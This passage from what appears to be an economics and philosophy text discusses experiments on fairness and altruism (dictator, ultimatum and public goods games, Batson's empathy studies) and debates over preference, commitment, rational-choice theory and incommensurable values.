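The formula's biggest success is with a game in which people look thoroughly selfish. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran an ultimatum game and a market game in all four cities. In the market game, nine proposers each offered a share of a fixed sum to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest offer. If the responder accepted, the proposer who made that offer kept the rest and the other eight got nothing. Bargaining in the ultimatum game differed from country to country, but in the market game proposers in every city raised their offers until, after five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything.

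Inequality aversion predicts this result whatever the proposers' values of α and β. With more than two players, the formula averages envy and guilt over all the other players, here nine. Suppose the sum is $10, the best offer so far is $9, and a proposer is considering offering $9.10.

- If she stays out, she gets nothing, the responder gets $9 and the winner gets $1. Her utility is −α × (9 + 1)/9, or about −1.11α.
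- If she bids, she gets $0.90, the responder gets $9.10 and eight proposers get nothing. Her utility is 0.90 − α × 8.20/9 − β × (8 × 0.90)/9, or about 0.90 − 0.91α − 0.80β.

Bidding is better for the proposer by 0.90 + 0.20α − 0.80β, which is positive for any β below 1. Envy (α) gives her an extra reason to bid. If she stays out, another proposer's offer will stand, so she can't prevent a lopsided outcome and can only try to get some of the money. In an ultimatum game, by contrast, a single responder can enforce equality by rejecting the offer.

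Fehr and Schmidt also checked whether the same mix of people could account for several games. From ultimatum results they set α at 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for another 30, 1 for another 30, and 4 for the remaining 10. They assumed that 40 per cent have a β above 0.5, because roughly that share of proposers offer an equal split. They then applied this mix to a four-person public goods game in which each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to every player. Someone with a high β is willing to contribute if the others do, but she dislikes being exploited, and with these payoffs a single free rider is enough to deter her. The chance that all four players have a high β is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, so cooperation should nearly always collapse. Across the studies they collected, an average of 73 per cent of players contributed nothing in the final round.

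The prediction changes if players can see what everyone contributed and pay to fine each other. A few envious players are then enough to keep the rest contributing, because free riders make them angry enough to pay for the fines. With the same mix of players, the model gives a 61 per cent chance that a group can sustain full cooperation. In an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter, about 80 per cent of players contributed everything in the last round. The purely selfish model predicts zero contributions with or without fines. These comparisons are rough, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge, but a mix chosen to fit one game fit others tolerably well, which is stronger evidence than refitting the formula to each game could provide.

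### Same payoffs, different choices

Estimates of α (envy) and β (guilt) differ between kinds of game, which they wouldn't if the two were fixed traits. Fehr and Charness describe a meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi that pooled 297 estimates from 41 articles. On Fehr and Schmidt's scale, average envy rises from 0.27 in dictator games to 0.73 in games where both players make decisions, while average guilt falls from 0.39 to 0.21. Average guilt is therefore higher than average envy in dictator games, although the model assumes guilt never exceeds envy. People may see each other more as opponents when both make decisions.

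In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) changed something that should matter even less, whether dictators could also take money. He gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. Of 24 dictators, 17 gave something. A second group could also take $1 from the other player, and only 16 of 46 gave anything. When a third group could take up to $5, only 5 of 50 gave, and the median dictator took $4.50. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar pattern, though he published it only in 2008, in an experiment where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

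Suppose a dictator would rather give $1, ending with $9 against the other's $6, than give nothing and end with $10 against $5. Letting her take a dollar adds the option of $11 against $4. If she cares only about payoffs, she might conceivably choose the new option, but it can't make giving nothing better than giving $1. So anyone who stops giving should start taking. List's averages imply that only about ten of the 46 took the dollar, which leaves around 20, or 43 per cent, who neither gave nor took. In the first group, 29 per cent gave nothing. With groups this small, the rise could be luck. But if preferences are as well-behaved as those Andreoni and Miller found, a person who prefers $9 and $6 to $10 and $5 should also prefer it to $11 and $4, which is further in the direction she dislikes. The share of givers should then not fall at all, but it fell from 71 per cent to about 35.

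List ran a final version in which both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. The possible payoffs were the same as before, and dictators could again take up to $5, but two thirds neither took nor gave.

Some people also avoid finding out how their choices affect others. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let dictators choose between $5 for each player and $6 for themselves with $1 for the other. According to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, 26 per cent took the selfish option. In another treatment, dictators saw only their own payoffs of $5 or $6. The other player's payoffs were either the same as before or swapped, so that the $6 option was better for both. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Only 56 per cent clicked, and 63 per cent made the selfish choice.

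No utility function over payoffs explains why a fair-minded person would refuse to click. If she knows which case she is in, she can take the equal split in one and the $6 in the other. Otherwise she has to make the same choice in both, which will sometimes be the wrong one. Clicking is free, so at least the 74 per cent who chose fairly when they knew the payoffs should want to click.

The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in an experiment that also hid dictators' choices from the experimenters. Catherine Molho and colleagues then ran a version in 20 countries, described by Dolan (2025) in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*. On average, 60 per cent of participants chose generously when they knew the consequences, and 41 per cent did when they could avoid knowing. The gap appeared in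 every country.

The evidence on intentions is less settled. In an experiment Sally Blount reported in 1995, responders received ultimatum offers from either the proposer or a random device. Some rejected unequal offers even from the device, so inequality itself bothers some people. But they demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer. A responder's α, the weight they put on being worse off than the other player, should not depend on who chose the offer. Fehr and Schmidt accept this, though they also cite two experiments by Gary Bolton and colleagues that found no effect of intentions.

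### What the additions cost

Andreoni and Miller anticipated some of this trouble. They suggested that a person's utility function might be consistent within any one setting but shift in a regular way when the setting changes, for instance when players lose their anonymity or the experimenter words the choice differently. Theorists have since tried to identify what causes these shifts.

Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of reciprocity accounts for intentions by adding a term to a player's utility that, in essence, multiplies how kind she is being by how kind she thinks the other player is being. Returning kindness for kindness raises her utility, and so does returning harm for harm. An offer from a random device carries no intention, so a low one gives her less reason to retaliate. But her utility now depends on her beliefs about what the other player meant. The experimenter can't observe those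 beliefs, and they depend on how the game is played. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out for this reason. Rabin's version covers only two players who move at the same time, so it can't be applied to the market game. If one player moves after the other, it can predict that the second player will cooperate even after being betrayed, which people almost never do. Later versions correct that mistake, but none of them helps explain the taking game, where the recipient does nothing that could be kind or unkind.

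A concern for self-image explains these choices better. If a person gets utility from thinking of herself as decent, ignorance lets her take the $6 without feeling that she has harmed anyone, so she doesn't click to find out. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the ordinary dictator game, but it looks like restraint when she could also take $5. Molho's team found that showing people's choices to other participants, under a pseudonym, made almost no difference, so the image that matters may be the one people have of themselves. But those participants were strangers, and Molho says that colleagues or neighbours might have more effect.

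The theory's weakness is that it doesn't specify which acts damage the image. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) found that people did not exploit this kind of ignorance when they were taking bribes. One explanation it offers is that in some places taking the largest bribe may not be a serious breach of the norm, so bribe-takers have less need of an excuse. That may be right, but predicting the result would have required knowing the norm beforehand.

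List's explanation appeals directly to norms. A person incurs a moral cost when she does what others in her position would think wrong, and she judges what that is from the options she is given. An experimenter who hands her money and asks whether she would like to share it is in effect asking for a gift, while one who lets her take money is not. Norms also explain why people who had sorted mail left each other's earnings alone.

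Economists can build such norms into the formula by replacing the equal split with whatever the person considers her fair share. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues did this in 2007, in an experiment that Fehr and Charness describe. Each player invested money at a randomly assigned rate of return, either 4 or 2, and dictators then divided what the pair had produced. If one player invests 100 at the high rate and the other invests 50 at the low rate, they produce 500 between them. A strict egalitarian gives the first player 250, a libertarian gives him the 400 he produced, and someone who rewards effort but not luck gives him 333, because he made two thirds of the investment. The team estimated that 44 per cent of their subjects were strict egalitarians, 18 per cent were libertarians and 38 per cent rewarded effort only. In a later sample of Norwegian and German students, the figures were 23,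 35 and 43 per cent.

Shares that vary this much are hard to generalize to a new group. Fehr and Schmidt's α and β could at least be estimated in one game and tested in another. A norm has to be identified again for each setting, ideally by asking people what they consider proper before observing their choices. If economists infer the norm from the choices it is supposed to explain, no choice can contradict the model.

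## Does doing what you prefer make you self-interested?

Once economists write concern for others into a utility function, an old suspicion returns. The dictator who gives away $3 is now maximising her own utility, exactly as the one who keeps everything is. Perhaps she is selfish too and just has unusual tastes. People who have never heard of a utility function make the same argument:

1. When people act deliberately, they do what they most want to do, all things considered.
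2. So every deliberate act satisfies a desire of the person who does it.
3. Acting to satisfy your own desire is selfish.

Philosophers call the conclusion, that everyone ultimately aims only at their own good, psychological egoism. The argument goes wrong at the third step, because whether a desire is selfish depends on what it is for, not on whose it is. If the nurse takes the post abroad because she wants the children's ward to have a nurse, the desire is hers, but it would be satisfied by what happens on the ward. If every desire of one's own counted as selfish, the word would apply equally to a parent who dies for a child and a parent who sells one, and we would need another word to distinguish them.

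An egoist can still say that the nurse really wants the satisfaction of having helped. Joseph Butler argued against this sort of egoism in sermons he published in 1726. He held that the pleasure of getting something usually depends on having wanted the thing itself. News that the ward has found a nurse, for example, pleases only someone who cares about the ward.

Suppose a father must choose between two futures. In one, his daughter is safe but he will believe she is dead, and in the other, she is dead but he will believe she is safe. If he cares only about his own feelings, he should choose the second, and I doubt many fathers would. The egoist can still say that the father chooses the first because choosing the second would be unbearable, even briefly. That might be true, but it is now a claim about psychology that needs evidence.

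Economists have a version of egoism, which Sen calls "definitional egoism", that needs no evidence. If your preferences are just your choices, and utility just records your preferences, then you maximise your own utility whenever you choose consistently, whether you are an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing the idea that we help people who are suffering in order to stop our own distress at seeing them suffer. If that's right, people should help less when they have an easier way to stop feeling distressed, such as leaving.

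In an experiment that Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students each watched a videotape of an actress playing Elaine, a fellow student who received electric shocks while she worked on a memory task. The students believed they were watching her live. After two of the ten rounds, Elaine was visibly suffering, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

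Half of the students could refuse to take the shocks and leave after watching two rounds, while the others would have to watch the remaining eight if they refused. Batson's team also showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very like or very unlike the student's own, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. The table shows the percentage who offered to take the shocks, with eleven students in each cell.

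| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 18 | 64 |
| Elaine like the student | 91 | 82 |

The students who had little in common with Elaine behaved as the egoistic account predicts. Most helped if they would otherwise have to watch, and most left if they could. The students who resembled her helped whether or not they could leave, which suggests that they wanted to end her shocks and not only their own discomfort.

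With eleven people per cell, the exact figures mean little, but Batson's group found the same pattern in other experiments. A better objection is that leaving a room doesn't stop you from thinking about the person in it. A student who felt for Elaine might have expected to feel sad or guilty all evening. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In their experiments, empathetic participants who had just received unexpected money or praise helped less. Batson's group responded by telling some participants that something else was about to lift their mood, and the empathetic ones still helped about as often.

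### The good feeling

Giving may also bring pleasure, apart from relieving anything unpleasant. James Andreoni, whose token experiments tested whether givers are consistent, called this "warm glow". Warm glow changes what economists should expect when a government pays for something that people also support privately.

Say a woman gives $100 a year to a food bank. The government then taxes her an extra $20 and gives it to the same food bank. If she cares only about how much money the food bank has, she should cut her own gift to $80, since that leaves both her and the food bank with as much money as before. If she enjoys giving, the tax is a poor substitute for it, so she will cut her gift by less.

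Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman isolated the warm glow of giving in a 2008 experiment. Participants could donate part of their money to a charity, but for every dollar they gave, the experimenters gave it a dollar less, so the charity received the same amount whatever they did. Even so, about 57 per cent gave something, and the average gift was 20 per cent of the money.

These people can't have been trying to increase the charity's income, unless they misunderstood the rules. But they needn't have donated for pleasure, either, since someone who thinks she ought to pay her share would also donate, and might not enjoy it. The experiment separates caring about the result from caring about one's own part in it, but it can't show whether people donated for pleasure or out of duty.

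In 1988, Batson's group tried to test whether empathetic people help others for the pleasure of helping. Participants expected to work on a task that could spare another person electric shocks, but some learned before they began that the person wouldn't get the shocks. If empathetic people help for that pleasure, they should have been disappointed to lose the opportunity. Instead, those who had reported strong empathy were as pleased as if they had prevented the shocks themselves.

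I think the experiments settle more than Batson's critics allow, though less than he hoped. People who feel for someone often want that person's suffering to end, and a wish to relieve their own distress, cheer themselves up or feel good about helping doesn't explain why. The experiments don't refute psychological egoism in general, because an egoist can always suggest another hidden reward. They also don't show how common this sort of motive is, and many of Elaine's observers were willing to leave without helping her.

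### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objects that economists use one preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her, and what she thinks ought to happen, as if these could never differ. This concerns him more than whether kindness is disguised selfishness.

Revealed preference makes this easy, but the reasoning is circular because economists explain behavior by preferences that they define by behavior. Sen thinks this approach rests on the idea that the only way to learn what people want is to watch what they choose. He recalls an English literature examination in Calcutta that asked candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then asked, "Whom would you choose?" But there are other sources of information about what people want, and a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration.

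Sen distinguishes two kinds of concern for others to show what is lost by equating preference with self-interest. Sympathy is concern that affects your own welfare. Commitment is acting for a reason that doesn't depend on your own welfare, even if doing so makes you worse off. You feel sympathy if knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick. You show commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

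A person avoiding a bad feeling and a person acting on a principle may do the same thing, but they respond differently when circumstances change. If torture troubles you only because hearing about it makes you feel sick, you have a reason to avoid the news, but avoiding it doesn't address your objection if you think torture is wrong. The dictators who declined to click a button that would have told them, for free, what the other player would get seem to have been protecting a feeling more than acting on a principle.

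In Sen's other illustration, two boys find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second immediately takes the large one. The first boy is upset and says this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one, of course. The second boy then asks why he is complaining, since that's the one he got.

If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's enjoyment of the large one would have pleased him more than eating it himself, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was the decent thing to do, even though it would have left him worse off. Geoffrey Brennan, whose doubts Peacock discusses in a later book on Sen, is not convinced that the story shows commitment, and it does leave room for other readings. The boy may have wanted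 credit for being generous, or expected his friend to follow the same rule of politeness. But in both cases he cares about something besides who eats which apple.

Sen writes that behavior based on sympathy "is in an important sense egoistic", because it may serve one's own utility. That seems to me a mistake, or at least a misleading label, with the same fault as the argument at the start of this section. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that a person can expect to feel better after helping without helping in order to feel better. The good feeling may be a by-product of an aim that concerns only the other person. On this reading, Batson's empathetic students acted from sympathy but were not egoists. Peacock distinguishes commitment by the reason a person acts on, not by how much welfare she expects from the act.

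Commitment doesn't have to be admirable. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* lists Sen's everyday examples, including voting, telling the truth and working conscientiously, but also loyalty to a group, whose cause may be bad. Daily life would be very strange without any commitment. In Sen's parody, a man asks the way to the railway station. Another man points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The first man agrees, intending to open it and check for valuables.

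Sen proposes replacing the single ranking with a ranking of rankings, or meta-ranking. The nurse could rank the two posts by how much each would benefit her, by the same measure but counting how her parents' loneliness would make her feel, or by where she is most needed. She might then rank acting on need first, acting on the ranking that includes her parents second, and acting on her own comfort last, yet still act on the second. A single ranking can record what she does but not her wish to do otherwise. However, a meta-ranking doesn't show which ranking she will act on, so it doesn't predict her choice.

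### The last apple

In 1993 Sen used another apple example, this time to attack the consistency rules themselves. As Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the bowl and others are present, so he takes nothing to avoid looking greedy. If the bowl had held two apples, he would have taken one.

- With apple a in the bowl, he can take a or nothing. He takes nothing.
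- With apples a and b in the bowl, he can take a, b or nothing. He takes a.

A man who takes apple *a* from a bowl of two, but takes nothing when *a* is the only apple there, appears to break the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if you choose one thing when you could have had another, you may not choose the other when you could have had the first. His choices still make sense, because he likes apples but dislikes being greedy, and whether taking *a* is greedy depends on what else is in the bowl.

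Sen calls this menu-dependence, and it can arise from information as well as manners. In another of his cases, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his host. List's dictators, many of whom stopped giving once the rules also let them take, may be another example.

Sen concludes that you can't tell whether a set of choices is inconsistent without knowing what the person was trying to do. For each bowl, the guest has a clear ranking and picks the option at the top, so in that sense he is maximising.

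### Is commitment already in the ranking?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts Sen's argument against revealed preference but rejects his further claim that commitment can compete with preference. For Hausman, a preference is a judgement that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant to how she values the options, including duties, promises and manners. The boy who would have taken the small apple would have enjoyed the large one more, but he ranked taking the small one higher because he also considered decency. Commitment can't compete with the ranking because it is one of the things that shape it.

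Hausman wants "preference" to mean a person's total ranking of the alternatives mainly because economists explain choices by combining preferences with beliefs. If preferences covered only some of what moves people, economists would need a further theory of how preferences and commitments combine to produce a choice, and the result would be the total ranking they could have started with. His account isn't circular, because the ranking is a state of mind that comes before the choice, and the choice also depends on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice does not reveal that he preferred death to a life with her.

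If a preference can take anything into account, the egoist can't infer that people are self-interested from the fact that they do what they prefer. Sen would agree. Much of his dispute with Hausman is about the word "preference". When Sen says that commitment involves choosing against one's preferences, he means something close to a ranking by personal welfare, and Hausman does not.

Messerli and Reuter, in *Decisions Against Preferences*, tested whether people ever choose against a ranking of Hausman's kind. Participants imagined that they had agreed to help a colleague or an acquaintance move furniture, and that friends then invited them to a lake on a beautiful day. They rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, all things considered, and then said what they would do. About 31 per cent of those who said they would help with the furniture had rated the lake higher. The pattern differed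 significantly from that of a control group choosing between a beach holiday and a city trip.

Hausman could reply that the participants rated how attractive the options were and left the promise out. Messerli and Reuter anticipated this, and in a second experiment they first explained that a rating should reflect every positive and negative aspect of an option. The results hardly changed, at 37 per cent for the acquaintance and 26 per cent for the colleague. But the explanation used a trip to Europe as its example, with new food as a positive and jet lag, homesickness and a missed meeting as negatives, and it included no obligations. The options didn't mention a promise either, only telling the colleague "that I cannot come". All of the choices were also hypothetical. The study shows that people readily use "valuable" in a sense that leaves out some of their reasons for choosing, but I don't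 think it shows that they choose against their considered ranking.

### Whose goal is it?

Sen later divided self-interest into three assumptions, which Cudd sets out. Self-centered welfare means that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption. Self-welfare goal means that her only goal is her own welfare. Self-goal choice means that she chooses whatever best serves her own goals, regardless of what they are or what other people's goals are. Sympathy violates only self-centered welfare. A woman who works to save the whales out of principle violates self-welfare goal, but she still pursues a goal of her own. Sen's most radical claim is that people can also violate self-goal choice.

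Suppose each of the four players in the public goods game is playing for a different charity and has no interest in the money for herself. Every dollar a player contributes still costs her own charity more than it brings in, so four unselfish people who each serve their own goal will contribute nothing, and all four charities will end up with less than they could have had. The charities would do better if the players were willing to act on a rule that suits everyone's goals, even when breaking it would serve their own.

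The philosopher Philip Pettit doubts that anyone can deliberately act on a goal that isn't their own. He accepts that commitment can change someone's goals. But to act deliberately is to pursue a goal in the light of one's beliefs, so any goal that moves me to act is mine. If the act served no goal of mine, it is hard to see why it would be my act. Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If something outside the person produces the committed act, it isn't really her action, but if her own motives produce it, her goals have not been displaced.

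Sen answers with an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are sitting by the window of a plane with the shade up, enjoying the sun. Your neighbor asks you to pull the shade down so that he can see his screen and play a computer game that you think is a silly waste of time. You pull it down. You are letting him pursue his own goal without adopting it as yours.

Pettit's defenders can say that your goal was to be a considerate neighbor, and I can't see what would stop them from finding such a goal behind any act. But the description isn't much use if you simply reached for the shade and never thought about being considerate. Cudd suggests that some commitments are tacit and regulate what we do without our making them conscious or explicit. Most people who are asked the way to the station just point to it, without weighing the advantages of lying or pursuing the goal of honesty. The act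 is still theirs, because it follows a norm they live by. That seems a fair description of a lot of ordinary conduct, though it means that people can act without pursuing a goal.

### Describing the options again

Defenders of the consistency rules have a simple reply to the last apple. The guest never faced the same option twice. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different things to do, and he ranks them differently:

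taking an apple and leaving one ≻ taking nothing ≻ taking the last apple

People who choose as Allais described can defend their choices as breaking no rule, because winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is arguably worse than just winning nothing.

Sen accepts something like this himself. As Osmani explains, Sen distinguishes "culmination outcomes", such as ending up with an apple, from "comprehensive outcomes", which also include how one came by it, and he thinks a rational person may rank the latter. But redescribing the options this way saves the axiom by giving up revealed preference, because you must already know that the guest cares about greed to know that the two apples are different options. You can't learn this from his choices alone, since he can never choose between "the last apple" and "an apple with one left over" from the same bowl.

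If an apple on Tuesday can count as a different outcome from an apple on Wednesday, then no two choices can ever conflict. Suppose a trader leads a man from A to B to C and back to A, charging him a dollar each time. The man can say that A after C is a different thing from A at the start, and that he was happy to pay for it. The philosopher John Broome avoids this by treating two outcomes as different only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other, so a difference in manners would count but the day of the week normally would not. This works, but it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about, and the thin version of the theory was supposed to assume nothing about what people want.

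### Can any behavior refute the theory?

The replies all make it harder for any behavior to count against rational-choice theory. Hodgson (2003) argues in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* that the theory can be adapted to fit any behavior, even that of non-human organisms, and so misses what is particular to human beings, such as culture and learning. Sugden (1991) objects to the defence that rationality is just consistency, because any theory of choice has to assume some consistent pattern, which would make the term "rational-choice theory" a tautology.

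Sen criticized the theory but did not go this far. He thought that the consistency requirement had "surprising cutting power" and that observation might refute it, at least in principle. In practice this is difficult because people's tastes change and they like variety, so choosing fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday doesn't prove that someone is inconsistent. In 1977 he guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

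Laboratory experiments have since given him part of an answer. Andreoni and Miller fixed the options in advance as amounts of money for two people, which made consistency a real test. Most of the simulated random choosers failed it, and nearly all the students passed. Fehr and Schmidt's formula was even more open to refutation, and the results of List's taking game counted against it. Even Hodgson's animals can be tested. John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues had rats press levers for root beer and Collins mix, and changed the number of presses needed for each drink. The rats responded much as the theory of demand predicts, though they could have done otherwise.

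So Hodgson's charge applies to the habit of choosing the description after seeing the behavior, not to every model that gives people a utility function. Used that way, "he must have preferred it" is as empty as Sen said it was. Redescription is also empty when all it does is remove a contradiction.

We can test a redescription by checking whether it predicts anything else. If the guest left the last apple because he didn't want to seem greedy, he should take it when he is alone in the room, or when the host mentions that there is a bag of them in the kitchen. If he still leaves it, the explanation was wrong. Hausman's all-things-considered rankings need the same support. Learning that someone ranked keeping her promise above going to the lake adds little to knowing that she kept it, unless we also know something about why, such as how much the colleague needed her, whether he would find out,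 and what she thinks a promise is.

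## Can every good be measured on one scale?

Someone who keeps a promise to help move furniture instead of going to the lake has chosen between two goods that have little in common. Economists represent the choice by giving each option a number. Critics answer that duty and sunshine have no common measure, and by this they could be denying any of three claims:

- Reduction: every good is really an amount of one thing, such as pleasure.
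- Pricing: one unit, such as the dollar, measures what every good is worth.
- Ranking: of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes these ideas. A painting's beauty reduces to pleasure, for example, if its being beautiful is nothing more than the pleasure it gives people who look at it. Jeremy Bentham thought that all values were quantities of pleasure, but most philosophers now find this implausible. Even if he was right, choosing might not get any easier. Some philosophers think the sharp thrill of good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach, though both pleasures, conflict as much as two separate values would.

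People can sometimes rank options without being able to price them. As Chang wrote in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on the subject, one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, compares a society that has basic liberties and enough wealth with a richer one that lacks those liberties. A person can rank the first society higher without knowing how many dollars a liberty is worth. For this reason Sen thinks that the lack of a common unit can "hardly be a remarkable discovery", since people can decide sensibly if they are clear enough about their priorities. Boot fairly replies that the difficulty is finding the right priorities, but that is a problem with ranking options rather than pricing them.

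The thin version of the model assumes only that people's rankings of options are complete, transitive and continuous. It doesn't assume that all goods reduce to a single value or can be priced, so the fact that people value many different things doesn't refute it. A critic has to show either that some options can't be ranked against each other, which is a separate dispute, or that continuity fails.

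### Several values, one ranking

A person with several values needs a way to combine them, and not every way works. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe several methods in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. Suppose the nurse is looking for a flat and cares about rent, size and distance from the hospital.

Someone comparing flats on rent, size and distance might rank one above another only if it is at least as good in every respect. Then she can't rank a cheap, small flat against an expensive, large one, so completeness fails. Or she might prefer whichever flat is better on two of the three criteria. If the order from best to worst is A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on size and C, A, B on distance, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so transitivity fails.

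Her third possibility is a lexical ranking of the kind Elster suggested, with rent first and size only as a tie-breaker. Such a ranking is complete, transitive and easy to apply. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers to make 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. Only 15 per cent of about 1,300 respondents gave fully transitive answers, and many of them could have been following a simple rule of this kind.

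If the number of options is finite, every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function. We can prove this by giving the number 1 to the lowest-ranked option, or to all of them if several tie for last, then 2 to the lowest of the remaining options, and so on until every option has a number. Higher-ranked options always end up with higher numbers.

The recipe works for lexical rankings too. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, a cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats. A woman wants above all to sit far back, and within a row she wants to sit as far to the left as possible, near the exit. If r is the row, counted from the screen, and c is the column, counted from the left, this function represents her ranking:

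u = 50r − c + 1

Moving back one row adds 50 points to a seat's score, while moving across the whole width of the cinema changes it by only 49. So no position in a row can make up for being one row closer to the screen, yet each seat has a single score.

### A ranking with no utility function

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that when goods vary continuously, a utility function cannot always represent a person's ranking of them. Suppose the safety and comfort of cars can each have any value from 0 to 1, and a buyer prefers any gain in safety, however small, to any gain in comfort. No utility function can represent her ranking of all the possible cars.

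1. At any level of safety x, she prefers the most comfortable car to the least comfortable one. So u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. At any higher level of safety, she prefers even the least comfortable car to every car at level x. So the gaps for different levels of safety never overlap.
3. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction. Since the gaps don't overlap, each level of safety would have a fraction of its own.
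4. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. So no such function exists.

This buyer can compare any two cars and never contradicts herself. The problem can arise even if she is willing to trade safety for mileage, because a strict rule for breaking ties is enough to cause it. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, imagines a buyer who trades safety against mileage in the ordinary way but always takes the higher mileage when two cars come out equal overall. He proves that a whole class of rankings built this way have no utility function either.

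Economists can still describe people like these if they give up the single number. In a paper in the same 1954 volume as Debreu's result, Melvin Hausner dropped the equivalent of the continuity axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Suppes (1955) reports in *Decision Processes*, a review of that volume, that each option then gets a list of numbers. Another contributor, Robert Thrall, discussed applications in which a person maximises the first number, then the second, and so on.

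### Ten dollars and a small chance of death

Few people choose from a continuum of cars, but probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the problem can arise even with three outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are death, life as it is now, and life with an extra $10. Continuity requires that, at some small enough chance of death, you would be indifferent between your present situation and a gamble that otherwise gives you the $10. A person who would refuse the gamble however small the chance of death ranks gambles first by the chance of survival and then by the chance of the money. This ranking has the same structure as Debreu's example, so no utility function represents it.

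But people do take gambles of this kind, such as crossing the street for a dropped $10 bill, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. Suppose that crossing carries a one in 100 million chance of being killed, and that this is the highest risk you would accept for the $10. If death scores 0 and being alive with the $10 scores 1, your present situation scores 0.99999999, so dying would be about 100 million times as bad as getting the $10 would be good. Continuity therefore allows a very strong preference for staying alive. Someone who refuses the gamble at one in a million may still accept it at a lower risk.

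People who cross the street may not be thinking about the risk, and might stay put if someone reminded them. But a person who really put survival first would hardly ever choose on the basis of money. In the cinema, the 50 seats in each row tie, so the preference for sitting on the left often decides. But two routes to work, or two lunches, almost never carry exactly the same risk of death, so she would have to choose between them on safety alone. She would also have to spend all her spare money on reducing risk further. Hardly anyone lives like this, or thinks they ought to.

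The same reasoning applies to the nurse who won't take any chance of breaking her promise to support her father. She could lose her post at home too. If keeping the promise mattered infinitely more than anything else, she would have to choose whichever post made her slightly more likely to keep it, even if that was the post abroad.

Two goods can be measured on a single scale even if, as people often think, no amount of one could make up for losing the other. Chang's example is that no amount of chocolate could equal the use of a little finger. Suppose each extra bar gives less pleasure than the last, so that all the chocolate in the world would never be worth more than 1 unit, while the finger is worth 1,000. Then no amount of chocolate makes up for losing the finger, but a large enough supply could justify a risk of less than one in a thousand of losing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of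 Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* makes the general point that such a superiority may still have a precise size.

### Refusing to name a price

Some philosophers object to a common scale on moral grounds, because of what putting a relationship on one does to it. Joseph Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because they believe companionship and money are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

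According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz holds that people can have certain relationships only if they believe companionship and money can't be compared. Someone who would put a price on companionship may have a fulfilling life, but is not capable of companionship of that kind. Raz does not think companionship is worth more than money, which would mean that anyone who gave it up for money was acting against reason. Chang objects that, on Raz's view, whether two things are comparable depends on which social conventions a person has joined.

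Elizabeth Anderson holds that calling a thing good means roughly that it is rational to have some favorable attitude toward it, and that different goods call for different attitudes. She thinks there is sometimes no good reason to compare their overall worth. Suppose the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. Anderson thinks that in ordinary moral thinking you would consider what you owe to your mother and to your friend, without estimating how much each is worth. She holds that a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. Chang answers that people sometimes have to make comparisons Anderson considers pointless, and that two things can be comparable without sharing some valuable ingredient.

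Much of this counts against pricing options but not against ranking them. If the same unit measured the value of a child and of a beach holiday, Chang notes, then our attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree, which is absurd. But the thin version of the model doesn't treat grief as a large amount of disappointment, because its numbers represent only how a person ranks options and gambles. A parent who would turn down any sum of money for a child still fits the thin version if they would accept some small enough risk to the child, as parents do when they drive their children to the beach.

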